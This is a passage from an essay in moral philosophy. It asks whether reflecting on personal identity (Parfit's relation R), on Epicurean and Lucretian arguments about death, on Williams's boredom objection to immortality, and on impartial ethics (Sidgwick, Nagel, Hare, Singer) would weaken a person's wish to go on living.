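The comparison between division and ordinary survival works only if ordinary survival is worth having. If relation R were worth nothing, the two would still be equally good, but neither would be worth having. The patient is right to be relieved because two people will carry on his mental life. He can accept everything so far and still have a strong reason to mind a fatal heart attack, which would leave nobody to carry it on and so end relation R along with his identity. The argument so far gives him a reason not to fear being divided, or perhaps being copied, but no reason not to fear death.

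### What the view did to Parfit

Parfit reports that his feelings changed a good deal when he stopped believing in a further self. Before that, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. Then the glass walls disappeared, and he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and his death, and more concerned about other people. His 1971 paper "Personal Identity" had already suggested that belief in a special kind of identity makes people more depressed by the thought of ageing and death. In a remark quoted in Velleman's essay *So It Goes*, Parfit distinguishes the fear of distant death from the fear of near death, and counts only the fear of distant death among the attitudes that are not wholly natural. Presumably, then, he did not expect a change of philosophy to do much to reduce the fear of near death.

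He brought the change about partly by redescribing his death as the fact that no later experiences would have certain connections to his present ones. Parfit gives a similar description in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) and remarks that in it "my death seems to disappear". But anybody's death could be described in a similar way. A mother could tell herself that after a certain date no experiences will have certain connections to the ones her daughter is having now. This would be accurate, but it is hard to see why it should comfort her.

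In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit says he is tempted by the slogan that what matters is reality, not how it is described. This counts against his redescription of death, since a death that is bad under one description is just as bad under another. He could answer that the ordinary description misleads people into thinking that death destroys a further self, and that the new description shows there was never such a self to destroy. But then ordinary life lacked it too, a point Parfit makes about the teletransporter when he says that what he fears will be missing is always missing. If the further self was always missing, losing it cannot be part of what is bad about death. Death does end relation R, so how bad death is depends on how much relation R is worth.

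Parfit does not claim to have stopped caring about his own future. He describes his remarks as a report of psychological effects and allows that others may react differently. He says that if he faced a firing squad at dawn, going over the arguments would only briefly stun his concern for his future, and that he would still be greatly distressed to learn he would later be in great pain. He also expects always to retain some intuitive belief in a further self, just as he feels afraid when he looks down from a skyscraper window although he knows he is safe. He thinks self-concern persists because evolution favours animals that look after their own futures, but adds that this does not show whether the concern is justified.

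His experience is a rough test of Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, since few people can have confronted these arguments more often. His wish to live seems to have weakened but persisted. This is only one case, but it is some evidence against the prediction that most people would become indifferent.

### What is relation R worth?

Parfit distinguishes two answers. The extreme claim is that if reductionism is true, people have no reason to be specially concerned about their own futures. The moderate claim is that relation R gives them such a reason.

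The extreme claim appeals both to some who reject reductionism and to some who accept it. Richard Swinburne, who believes in a further self, argues that psychological and physical continuity have no value in themselves, so if survival involved nothing more, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. John Perry, a reductionist, makes the milder claim that he has some reason to prevent his own future pain, but only the same reason he has to prevent a stranger's, unless the pain would also interfere with his present projects. A reductionist who accepted Swinburne's conditional would therefore become indifferent to his own survival, while one who accepted Perry's view would only become impartial between himself and others.

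Parfit defends the moderate claim by pointing out that parents who love their children have reason to be specially concerned about them, although they are not identical with them. A relation other than identity can therefore justify special concern. A defender of the extreme claim can ask why the parents should care now about what happens to the child later, since the child's own future raises the same problem. Parfit once wrote that the further fact was like the sun, and that after sunset the moon, meaning the continuities, might be brighter than anything else in the sky. He later conceded that Swinburne could reply that night is not day. Parfit rejects the extreme claim and thinks that relation R gives a reason for special concern, though perhaps a weaker one than the further fact would have given. But he admits that he has no argument to refute either claim.

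Anticipation is the most difficult case for the moderate claim. A father may be more upset about his daughter's coming operation than he would be about his own, but he cannot anticipate her pain as he would his own. In his interview with Cogito, Parfit allows that this kind of concern may depend on false beliefs about identity, and that people who lost those beliefs might find it groundless. Other kinds of concern might remain. One comes from a person's projects, which she is usually the best person to complete. Another is like her affection for family and friends.

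The interviewer asks what would happen to concern based on projects if a completely different person could carry them out as well or better. Parfit says that on Perry's account one would then have less reason to want to survive. This comes close to the more exact form of the prediction, that people's only remaining categorical desires would be ones someone else could fulfil just as well. But the woman of forty feels affection for her sister and would not accept a replacement for her. Learning that her sister is a body and a series of connected events would probably not change this. If she feels the same kind of affection for herself, reductionism does not give her a reason to accept a replacement for herself.

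So the metaphysics does not remove the problem about the order of reflection, because two people can agree about every fact of personal identity and still disagree about whether relation R deserves special concern. The woman's answer will probably depend on whether she began by thinking about her sister or about the impartial principle.

### Did anyone rely on a deep self?

Mark Johnston thinks that everyday self-concern never rested on a deep self. In "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997), he argues that people provide for their old age and worry about their health without relying on any theory of what they are. Some also picture themselves as souls, but their worry isn't justified by that picture and can survive without it. He calls this general position minimalism. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (1989), a long review of Parfit's book, Adams also disputes the practical conclusions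 Parfit draws from reductionism.

Johnston also attacks Parfit's argument that if identity just consists in facts about continuity, only those facts can be what matters. If everything consists in the arrangement of particles, and no arrangement matters in itself, the same reasoning would show that nothing matters. It seems better to say that some arrangements matter because of what they make up. Continuity could then matter because it makes up a person's continuing life, and nothing deeper would be needed.

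Parfit's response, as he explains it to Cogito, distinguishes questions about what happens from questions about which words apply. Suppose his brother is irreversibly unconscious and a machine keeps his heart beating. Doctors may call him alive. But if being alive now consists only in having a beating heart, and the heartbeat has no moral importance, then his being alive has no moral importance either. This is persuasive about the brother, because hardly anyone values a heartbeat for its own sake. But Relation R consists of memories, attachments and plans, which people do value. Even if Parfit is right that a fact like this matters only if the facts it consists in matter, the woman of forty can still find a great deal to care about in her memories, attachments and plans.

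Johnston and Parfit also disagree about division. Johnston thinks a man about to divide can reasonably extend his self-concern to both successors, but doubts that this exotic case shows what he should care about in ordinary life. Parfit tells Cogito that this kind of reply is unreasonable. He argues that when two things always go together, we should find out which one matters by imagining them apart, as scientists separate two factors in an experiment. But concern may not behave like a cause in an experiment. If a widow's wedding ring melted in a fire, she might have the gold made into two rings for her daughters and treat both as she treated the old one, but it would not follow that she had never cared about the ring itself.

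The best evidence against Johnston is that people considering the middle of Parfit's series feel sure that "Will it be me?" must have a yes-or-no answer. In his Cogito interview, Parfit credits Williams with first showing this, and he thinks only something like a soul could justify such certainty. So if reductionism is true, people probably do have a false belief. That doesn't show that their wish to live depends on it. Parfit's own concern weakened when he changed his mind, but the man who replied to Ngo stopped worrying about sleep and still wanted the person he is to go on existing. Johnston may therefore be wrong that the metaphysics makes no difference to anyone, but right that most self-concern doesn't need a deep self.

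### No self and no story

Buddhist writers reached a similar view many centuries before Parfit and drew stronger conclusions from it. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva observes that everyone dislikes suffering and asks what is so special about oneself. He thinks people guard against tomorrow's suffering because they mistakenly believe the same self will be there to feel it. He argues that a series of moments or a collection of parts, like a queue or an army, is not a real thing in its own right. He concludes that suffering has no owner, so if it ought to be prevented at all, it ought to be prevented wherever it occurs, and no one has grounds for putting "his own" first.

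*Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) places this argument in the Mahāyāna tradition, to which Śāntideva belonged. The tradition traces suffering to attachment, aversion and confusion, and holds that the worst moral confusion is to regard oneself and what is one's own as specially important. It rejects the distinction between prudence and morality as false. It also attributes much bad conduct to the fear of death, and its pictures of the wheel of life show the wheel in death's jaws. The paper adds that nobody is justified in putting himself at the centre of the world, because everybody could do so equally well. This argument supports impartiality, but it would be just as strong if people had souls.

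Parfit feels some kinship with these writers. An appendix to his book quotes the monk Nāgasena, who tells a king that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that there is no person to be found there. In an interview with Cogito, however, Parfit says he does not accept the no-self view, because he thinks persons exist. He claims only that we could describe reality just as well without mentioning them.

Śāntideva's argument does not lead to indifference about survival. If suffering is bad although it belongs to nobody, happiness can presumably be good although it belongs to nobody, and a death that prevents forty happy years prevents something good. It is an argument against giving extra weight to one's own forty years. Near the end of the poem, Śāntideva himself prays to remain for as long as space and the world last, so that he can dispel the world's suffering. This is a very strong instrumental wish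 to survive. He fits the prediction more exactly than Parfit does, because he would presumably not mind if someone else dispelled the suffering instead.

Monks also do much more than follow an argument. According to Parfit in Cogito, the no-self view is very hard to believe, and one main aim of Buddhist meditation is to absorb it until it affects one's emotions. A study of Tibetan monastics, discussed later, tested whether this works and had a surprising result. Even if it does work, it would be unclear whether a monk's feelings changed because he saw that something was true or because he had practised for thirty years.

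Galen Strawson reaches an even less troubled view of death without this training. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), he distinguishes people who experience themselves as something present in both the distant past and the distant future from people who do not. He puts himself in the second group and says he has no sense of his life as a story. In *Things That Bother Me* (2018), he argues that a person's future is not a possession that death could take away. Leaving aside pain and other people's grief, he thinks the person who dies is deprived of nothing, just as a piece of string is deprived of nothing by not being longer.

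The argument is easiest to accept for someone with Strawson's temperament, who does not think of the rest of his life as already his. But people can miss out on something they never owned, as a child does who never gets the chance to go to school. People, unlike pieces of string, also have wishes about how long they will last. Someone who doesn't live her life as a story may still badly want to see an eclipse next summer, which gives her a reason to live until then. Even if Strawson is right that her death would take nothing from her, she may prefer to go on living. The prediction is correct only if most people would lose that preference. It is doubtful that reflection would give most people Strawson's temperament, let alone that they would be correcting a mistake if it did.

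### Death, copies and the years ahead

Suppose the woman of forty becomes a convinced reductionist. If she also accepts the moderate claim, she can consistently want to live about as much as before. She can fear her death because it will end her relation R, without believing that it will destroy some further thing. She can also take some comfort in the looser links that death leaves in place, such as other people's memories of her and the effects of her advice. But she can't consistently treat her own death as trivial merely because a person is only a body and connected events, and still treat her sister's death as a catastrophe, since the same is true of her sister. If she instead accepts the extreme claim in Perry's form, she will mind her own death as she minds a stranger's, though her projects may give her further reason to mind it.

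She may also come to worry less about having little time left. In an interview with Cogito, Parfit describes someone who cares equally about past and future experiences. At the end of eighty years he has nothing to look forward to, but he has as much to look back on as he had to look forward to at birth, so the approach of death doesn't distress him. Parfit agrees that such a person might still have preferred to live for several centuries. This consolation depends on a view about time, so someone who believes in souls could accept it too.

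Reductionism makes much more difference to the question of copying. If the woman thinks that relation R is what matters, whatever its cause, she should regard the teletransporter as about as good as a spaceship. Her hand may still shake over the button, as Parfit expected his would. She could refuse to press it and remain a reductionist if she thought relation R mattered only when her own brain carried it, but she would then have to explain why that brain is so valuable when an exact duplicate would work just as well. If she holds the extreme claim, she can agree that being copied is as good as ordinary survival while thinking that neither gives her any special reason to care. The copy would still be useful, because it could finish her work and keep her sister company.

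Reductionism is most likely to weaken the wish to live in cases of gradual change. Connectedness fades over the years, and Parfit argues that it can be rational to care less about the parts of one's future to which one is less connected. Because this discount depends on lost connections rather than time itself, it would make almost no difference between tomorrow and next month but could make a large difference over forty years. The woman might want very much to be alive at forty-one and care only moderately whether she reaches eighty. Parfit notes a possible reply, that the connections never weaken enough in an ordinary life to justify caring less. Even if the reply fails, she still has a strong reason to mind dying soon, and she keeps some concern for herself at eighty as long as some of the connections remain.

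Long moral reflection could cause this kind of change. If centuries of thought replaced most of the woman's memories, desires and plans, the person at the end would have about as little direct connection with her as she has with the girl of six. On Parfit's view she could reasonably care less about becoming that person, and might prefer to stop reflecting sooner.

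## Can one be argued out of minding death?

A woman who cares little about who she will be in several centuries may still very much mind dying next week. Three other arguments could make her less troubled by death without changing her view of what a person is. They concern death itself, the prospect of living forever, and where her wish to live comes from.

### When death is, we are not

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, tells his reader to get used to the thought that death is nothing to us. He argues that good and evil require awareness, which death ends. While we exist, death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist, so it concerns neither the living nor the dead. He adds that it is foolish to dread something that will not hurt when it arrives.

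Luper, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Death* (revised 2026), fills in the steps that the letter leaves out. In outline they are:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad.
2. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have such experiences.
3. Her death is not an experience, and it causes her to have none.
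4. Therefore her death is neither good nor bad for her.

This is an argument about being dead. Dying may hurt a great deal, and nothing in the four steps denies it.

The premise about causes is the weakest. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it spares him the pain of surgery, even if it brings him no pleasure later. If it keeps him unconscious through his daughter's wedding, it is bad for him because of the joy he misses. So an event can be good or bad for someone because of the experiences it prevents. The claim that only experiences matter in themselves is also open to doubt. On a preference theory, if a mother wants her son to be happy, his happiness is good for her even if she never hears of it.

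Nagel built his account of death on this idea of loss. On the deprivation account, death is bad for people because of the good life it takes from them, and being dead is not itself a bad condition. Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust, but nobody thinks death has therefore been worse for him. Nagel answers the objection that what people don't know can't hurt them with the case of an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his needs, and he does not mind his condition, which is roughly the one he was in at three months old. It is still a terrible misfortune for the man he was, because of the life he could have had.

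The usual way to make this precise is to compare whole lives:

badness of a death = lifetime well-being without that death − lifetime well-being with it

Luper imagines that Hilda dies painlessly at twenty-five and would otherwise have had twenty-five good years followed by five of suffering. If a good year counts for 2 and a year of suffering for −3, her death deprives her of a net value of 50 − 15 = 35. If the twenty-five years would have been wretched, the result could be negative, in which case her death would have been good for her.

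It is hard to say when Hilda is worse off, since a dead woman has no level of well-being. Perhaps she is worse off at no particular time. Her life can still contain less well-being in total than a longer one would have, just as six is less than seven without being so at any particular time. A more serious difficulty is that too many things seem to count as misfortunes on this comparison. Most people's lives would go better if they were geniuses, yet few would say that their lack of genius harms them. Nagel raises a similar doubt about whether mortality is a misfortune for humans, since blindness isn't one for a mole. He replies that living beyond a limit can be just as good even if the limit is normal for the species. In any case, the doubt has little force for a woman of forty, because it is normal for her to hope for another forty years.

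### What a convinced Epicurean would still want

Suppose Epicurus was right all the same. The woman of forty would have no reason to dread being dead, and she could stop picturing it as lying awake in the dark. If she had wanted to live partly because she thought death would be bad for her, she would lose that reason too.

She could keep her categorical desires, the ones that give her a reason to stay alive, because they need not depend on any belief about what is bad for her. In Luper's example, a father wants his daughter to have a good start in life and can help her only if he lives. He doesn't have to think that his death would harm him. The premises also allow that more life would be good for the woman. An operation that saves her life can benefit her by letting her have more pleasant experiences, even though dying on the table would not have harmed her. This is an odd combination of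 views, but it leaves her with a reason to have the operation.

Epicurus himself did not recommend indifference to life. His wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end, though he prefers the most pleasant life to the longest, as people prefer better food to more of it. Epicurus also mocks the pessimist who says it is best to die soon after birth, arguing that a man who believed this would not still be alive.

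Another part of Epicurus's teaching threatens the wish to live more. He held that the aim of life is freedom from pain and fear, and that someone who has it needs nothing further. A person who wanted nothing more would leave nothing unfinished when she died. In *De Rerum Natura*, the Roman poet Lucretius made a similar point about mourners. He wrote that they list what the dead man has lost, including the small sons who used to run to him for kisses, but forget that he no longer wants any of it.

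That is true of the dead man, but his wishes may still have given him a reason to live while he had them. People want some things only if they will still want them when they get them. Someone who orders dinner for eight o'clock, for example, does not care whether it arrives if she will have lost her appetite by then. But a father wants his daughter to thrive whether or not he will be there to want it.

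He could try to make the wish conditional, so that he wanted his daughter to have a good start only if he lived to see it. Luper considers making every desire conditional in this way, so that death could never frustrate one. He argues that this policy backfires, because death can also prevent people from forming new desires and satisfying them. To avoid that loss too, they would have to give up all the desires whose satisfaction would have done them good. Even if the policy is unwise, some people might carry it out and be left with little or no concern for their own survival. But they would have lost that concern by training their desires, not by accepting the argument that death is nothing to us. Someone who accepted only the argument would fear death less and could still want to live nearly as much as before.

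### The years before birth

Lucretius also compared the time after death with the time before birth, which he called nature's mirror of the time to come. People not yet born during Carthage's wars felt nothing, and they will feel nothing after they die. Since nobody is upset about having missed the ages before their birth, it seems inconsistent to be upset about missing the ages after their death.

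Nagel first replied that the time before birth and the time after death are not alike. Someone who dies would have lived longer if she had not died then. But she could not have been born much earlier, because an earlier child would have been someone else, so her late birth did not deprive her of anything. However, a woman who grew from an embryo frozen for thirty years could apparently have been born thirty years sooner. Frederik Kaufman answers that this might be true of the organism but not of the person, since a different childhood would have produced a different stream of consciousness. His answer requires a psychological view of persons, which many philosophers reject.

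In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel later treated people's different attitudes to death and to the time before birth as part of a more general difference in how they regard the future and the past. Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, even if the past one was worse. If people care more about future goods than past ones, they will naturally mind dying more than not having been born earlier. This bias toward the future is a better explanation of the difference than a justification for it. Parfit thought people would be better off without the bias.

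A better justification comes from what people are trying to do. The woman can finish a piece of work or watch her friends grow old only in the future. If she had been born forty years earlier, she might have filled the extra years with other projects, but they would not have continued the ones she has now. Luper warns that a genie asked to lengthen a life might add the years to the person's past. Most people would feel cheated. They might still like a longer past, and someone certain to die tomorrow could reasonably prefer to have lived a thousand splendid years instead of fifty.

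This last preference also shows how someone could accept Lucretius's comparison without becoming indifferent to death. A person could become consistent by starting to regret having been born so late. If the woman instead becomes consistent by minding death less, she may stop wanting more years merely for the sake of having more. But she will still want the years in which she can do what she cares about, all of which are ahead of her.

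Lucretius also offers the consolation that living longer does not shorten the time one will spend dead. Someone who dies today will be dead for no less time than someone who died months ago. If the deprivation account is right, this is beside the point, because how bad death is does not depend on how long one is dead.

### Three hundred years of Elina Makropulos

Lucretius also remarks that living on brings no new delight. Bernard Williams turned a similar suspicion into an argument against living forever. His example was Elina Makropulos, who had used up her categorical desires after three centuries, and he thought the same would happen to anyone. He set two conditions that an endless life must meet for a person to have reason now to want it. It must clearly be that person who lives it, and the life must be suitably related to the aims that person now has in wanting to survive.

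Williams thought that no endless life could meet both conditions. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could make sense to a woman of that character will eventually have happened to her, and she will be bored. She could escape boredom by acquiring new interests every century until nothing of her old character remained. But it would then be less clear that the later woman was Elina, and Elina's present aims give her little reason to want that woman's life.

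John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures are self-exhausting. For example, a woman who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may not want to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as music, good food and sex, return as long as people leave enough time between them. The philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses this spacing in its summary of the paper, since even a repeatable pleasure may grow dull if someone pursues it mechanically.

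In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) defend the reply with Corliss Lamont's remark that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. The example is weaker than it looks, because a man who wanted to die could still enjoy a cold drink. Wanting water therefore seems to be a conditional desire, like wanting food or clothing. Fischer needs a pleasure that someone would want to stay alive for, and music is a more plausible candidate.

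Their examples of projects that concern other people are stronger. New viruses keep appearing, so a doctor who wanted to cure diseases might never run out of work. Someone who set out to read every interesting novel would finish the list and find that writers had added to it. Shelly Kagan objects that a mathematician would eventually come upon a problem she had never solved and think "so what?" Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people value such activities for more than the new information they provide. It would be bizarre for someone who had had many friends to say that they had now got everything there was to get out of friendship.

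None of this shows that a real mathematician would still enjoy her subject after a million years. But Williams said that boredom was unavoidable, so his critics only need to show that it could be avoided. They quote Connie Rosati, who thinks that whether someone gets bored would depend on the person. Some people find nearly everything interesting, and others are content with very little.

Williams's worry about changing character is also less serious than he supposed. The woman of forty may want to take up new interests, and may be glad she has outgrown the ones she had at six. Luper argues that if her desires changed gradually, the stages of a very long life could remain continuous even if distant stages had little in common. She might then care only moderately about the distant stages, but that would be no reason to prefer annihilation.

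Even if Williams was right about endless life, his argument gives the woman no reason to stop wanting the next decade. A guest who knows she would hate a party that never ended can still want to stay for another hour. Williams himself thought an early death is a misfortune because it frustrates a person's categorical desires. According to an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Scheffler has pointed out that the argument applies to extremely long lives as much as to endless ones, so it is relevant to someone who hopes to live for a thousand years. But Elina is a character in a play, and nobody knows whether real people would tire of life after three centuries.

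A person whom Williams convinced would therefore stop wanting to live forever but would mind dying soon as much as before. His argument does, however, raise a problem for idealisation procedures that give people a very long time to think. If the woman's idealised self had reflected for ten thousand years, she might be indifferent to survival because she was bored, as Elina was. Her indifference would then be a side effect of the procedure's length and would not show that she had discovered anything about the value of life. Anyone who wanted to rely on her verdict would first need a way to prevent that boredom.

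### A wish that natural selection explains

Animals that do nothing to avoid death tend to leave few offspring. Natural selection would therefore have given people a strong wish to live whether or not their lives were worth living. Someone who reflects on this may conclude that the wish is no guide to what is worth wanting and that a fully informed person would set it aside. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit an attitude by explaining where it came from.

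But natural selection also explains much else that people care about. Parents who did not care about their children would have left fewer descendants, and so would people who felt nothing for their companions and whom nobody trusted as a result. Natural selection also explains why people enjoy food and sex and dislike pain. If the woman must set aside her wish to live because of its origin, she must also set aside her sympathy and her love of pleasure. She would then have no reason to care about anyone, so she would not become a selfless person who cared about everyone equally.

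A defender of the argument must show how concern for survival differs from our other concerns. They might say that natural selection favours sympathy for relatives and useful allies but does not explain concern for distant strangers, which people reach by reasoning. But that reasoning normally starts from the thought that suffering matters when it happens to oneself or to someone one loves. If the origin of that thought discredits it, extending it to strangers will not make it credible again. Otherwise, the woman can also reason from her own wish to live to the principle that each person has reason to want to live.

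A more promising suggestion is that people know from experience that pleasure is good, whatever caused them to like it, but no experience shows in the same way that it is good for them in particular to survive. On this view, the woman would still have a reason to live, because she must be alive to have any pleasures, but she might not mind if an equally happy stranger took her place. This suggestion does single out survival and comes close to what the prediction requires. However, it depends mostly on the claim that only pleasure is good in itself. The evolutionary argument adds little for someone who already accepts that claim, and someone who rejects it can point out that the woman's affection for her sister is just as vivid to her as her enjoyment of a meal.

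The suspicion may be partly right about the bare urge to live, whose evolutionary origin helps explain why it can override a person's considered judgement. But the wish to see a sister grow old is different, because the woman can think about it, compare it with her other wishes and ask whether she still endorses it.

The argument also fits badly with theories of idealised preference. An evolutionary explanation is most damaging to a belief that is supposed to match some independent fact. If natural selection would have made people believe that survival was valuable whether or not it was, their belief is poor evidence that it is. But the claim that idealised preferences fix a person's good rests on subjectivist theories, on which there is no independent fact for the wish to survive to match. The wish's origin matters only if learning about it would change what the woman wants. Brandt's test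 of whether a desire survives repeated exposure to the facts applies here as well. People who learn why sugar tastes good to them do not usually stop liking it. Parfit accepted the evolutionary explanation of self-concern and did not stop caring about his own future.

How much the argument weakens a person's concern for survival depends on what else she believes. If she applied it to every attitude that natural selection helps explain, she would care very little about survival or anything else. If she made an exception for pleasure, she would still want to live for the sake of future pleasures. If she accepted the evolutionary explanation but denied that it discredits her wish to survive, she could want to live as much as before.

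## Does impartial morality leave room for special concern for one's own life?

Unlike the arguments about death or natural selection, moral arguments require the woman of forty to think about other people. She can accept that dying would be a real loss to her and still face the challenge of explaining why she minds it so much more than a stranger's death. If moral reflection in particular, rather than any long reflection, weakens the wish to live, this challenge is the most likely reason.

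### From one life to all of them

*The Methods of Ethics* moves from self-interest to impartiality in a few steps. Sidgwick begins with a single person and finds it self-evident that she should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later merely because it comes sooner. Her good on the whole is the sum of her goods at different times. He then forms the idea of universal good in the same way, by adding together the goods of different people. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one person's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. Since a rational being ought to aim at good generally, Sidgwick concludes that each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as their own.

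Sidgwick makes an exception for goods that are smaller, or that a person is less able to know about or bring about. In ordinary life, a person knows when she is hungry and can cook her own supper, so she could spend most of her time on herself and a few people near her and still be impartial in principle. Sidgwick also expects a "plain man" to say without hesitating that it would not be morally right to seek his own happiness if it cost someone else a greater happiness and nobody else gained. Perhaps he would, but he would only be saying what is right, and a man who knows that he ought to give up his seat in a lifeboat may still badly want to keep it.

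Sidgwick's first step even supports the wish to live. If when something happens in her life makes no difference to how much it matters, the woman should care as much about being alive at seventy-five as at forty-one, so following Sidgwick could make her more eager to reach old age than she was at the start. Parfit, by contrast, thought she might reasonably care less about her distant self.

In his Tanner Lecture *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel arrives at impartiality by asking people to take an objective standpoint, from which each sees herself as one person among others. He imagines a burned man in hospital who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the man groaning in the next bed could give him a reason to want that man to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful. Pain therefore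 gives everyone a reason to want it relieved, whoever is suffering. Nagel calls such reasons agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason, such as a person's reason to pursue her own interests, has to refer to the person who has it.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare bases his argument on the meaning of moral words. Suppose that the woman and a stranger need the same dose of a drug. Hare asks her to imagine being the stranger, with all of his wishes. If she does this fully, he thinks, she will acquire a wish, as strong as the stranger's, about what should happen to her if she were in his place. A moral judgement must apply to both positions alike, so she has to weigh the two wishes as she would weigh any two wishes of her own. This method is impartial, but it relies on her wish to live. If she no longer minded whether she lived, there would be almost nothing to weigh against the stranger's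 wish, and he would get the drug even if he wanted it only mildly.

### Forty years against forty-one

Suppose the woman has forty good years left and values each as much as fifty of a stranger's. She would then keep her life rather than give a stranger anything less than 40 × 50 = 2,000 years. No single stranger could live that long, but a group could gain that many years between them. If she simply adds up their years, she would let forty-nine strangers her age die rather than give up her place.

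After long reflection she becomes fully impartial and values a stranger's year as much as her own. She would now give up her forty years if a stranger would gain forty-one. The number of years a stranger must gain before she would give up her life has fallen by about 98 per cent, but, as with the man who once put himself before ten strangers, the reason may be only that she now cares more about other people. A better test of her concern for her own life is what she would go through to stay alive when nobody else's life depends on it. Suppose she would have accepted a year of chemotherapy before she began to reflect. If she would still accept it, she cares about her life as much as she ever did, but if she would now accept no more than a week, she cares less. She would refuse to give up her forty years for a stranger to gain thirty-nine in either case, so that refusal doesn't show whether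 her concern for her own life has fallen.

Impartiality also requires a person to give her own life at least as much weight as a stranger's. If she would cross a city to save a stranger but wouldn't cross the road to save herself, she is being partial to him. So an impartial person can be indifferent to her own death only if she is indifferent to everybody's. Tallis claims in *Death & The Philosopher* that if none of us cared about death, none of us would care about each other. This is close to the truth about fully impartial people, but too hasty as a claim about people in general, because someone can be calm about his own death and heartbroken by his wife's.

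### A new person in her place

Giving everyone equal weight does not mean treating people as replaceable. A mother may love her three children equally, and would save two rather than the third if she had to choose, but she would not think a new baby made up for the child who died. An impartial person could care about everyone in this way, including herself.

The woman would also have to accept the total view to regard herself as replaceable. Ingmar Persson's *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) describes this view as the aim of increasing total pleasure and reducing total pain, whether by making existing beings happier or by adding more happy ones. The rival prior-existence view counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever one decides. On the total view, if the woman died and someone new came into existence and had forty equally good years, the total would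 be the same, so she would have no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

| The woman's attitude | An existing stranger would gain | A new person would get forty equally good years | Nobody would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts her own years fifty times | Gives up her life for more than 2,000 years | Refuses | Refuses |
| Impartial, prior-existence view | Gives up her life for more than 40 years | Refuses | Refuses |
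| Impartial, total view | Gives up her life for more than 40 years | Is indifferent | Refuses |
| Has no concern for her own life | Gives up her life for any gain | Is indifferent or accepts | Is indifferent |

The third attitude fits the more exact form of the prediction about reflection. The woman's only remaining reason to stay alive is a wish that there be good years of life, which someone else could fulfil just as well. Yet she would still refuse to die if nothing were gained by her death, because the world would then contain forty fewer good years. Ordinary deaths bring no such gain. When someone dies of cancer, for example, no new life starts as a result. Even if reflection turned everyone into a strict total utilitarian, it would not follow that the deaths of people now living would be little or no loss.

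Singer developed the idea of replaceability for animals and tried to exempt persons from it. Delon's *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* gives the usual grounds for the exemption: persons are self-conscious, make long-term plans and have preferences about their own futures. Singer at first tentatively suggested that the total view might apply to beings who are not self-conscious and the prior-existence view to those who are. Persson reports that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* and tried treating preferences as debts, so that an unfulfilled wish is a debit and fulfilling it only brings the account back to zero. If the woman's death left ten of her wishes unfulfilled, a new woman with ten fulfilled wishes would not offset them. But hardly anyone gets everything they want, so this accounting implies, as Singer himself saw, that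 nearly every birth leaves the world worse off.

*What's the Point of Self-consciousness* (2016) objects that Singer's preference utilitarianism cannot rule out killing one person to satisfy the stronger preferences of another. It adds that he has not shown that the ordinary rule against killing is safe under the hedonism he later adopted. Singer's exemption also protects the woman because she already has preferences about her future, so it gives her no reason to give them up and would protect her less if reflection removed them.

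Hare gave more weight than Singer to people who do not yet exist. In a 1975 paper on abortion, he argued that people who are glad nobody prevented their birth should, other things being equal, not prevent the birth of others who would be glad to be born. In an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer cites Hare's use of the golden rule to show that the rule does not settle a dispute about animals. The rule also doesn't settle the dispute about people who do not yet exist, because the woman can agree to treat others as she would want them to treat her and still think that a person who is never born isn't there to be treated well or badly.

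### Reasons of her own

Sidgwick did not think his argument would move a determined egoist. In the last chapter of *Methods of Ethics*, he concedes that an egoist can decline to call his own happiness part of universal good and claim only that it is what he has reason to seek. Sidgwick thought it contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he could not see how to prove that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate aim. Even someone who finds benevolence self-evident may think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to anything else, as Sidgwick said he himself did.

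This is his dualism of practical reason. In *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Skorupski calls its two sides egoism and impartialism. The dualism would be harmless if both sides always recommended the same conduct, but Sidgwick admitted that utilitarian morality demands more sacrifices than common sense does and so conflicts with self-interest more often. If he was right, the woman could see that forty-one years are more than forty and still keep her forty without being irrational. Someone who agrees with Śāntideva that suffering has no owner will deny the distinction this depends on.

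Nagel thinks that the objective standpoint leaves room for personal reasons. If he badly wanted to become a first-rate pianist, he would have a strong reason to practise, and other people could recognise that reason without having much reason to care whether he practised. He criticises the assumption that only agent-neutral reasons are real, which he attributes to Hare, who considers only what one would want to happen from all points of view. A "utilitarian extremist" might tell the aspiring pianist to give up his ambition if his playing would not make the world better. In his Tanner lectures, Nagel allows that someone could choose such self-transcendence, but he sees nothing that requires it.

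The woman has both kinds of reason to live. Nagel lists life, along with health, food and freedom, among the general goods that anyone has reason to care about, so the woman has some reason to want to live even when she regards herself as one person among billions. If she also wants to finish restoring an old boat, that gives her a further reason, which is mostly her own. Her death therefore still matters when she considers it with detachment. Nagel remarks that when people look at things objectively, there seem to be too many values rather than none, and those that come from other lives drown out those that come from one's own.

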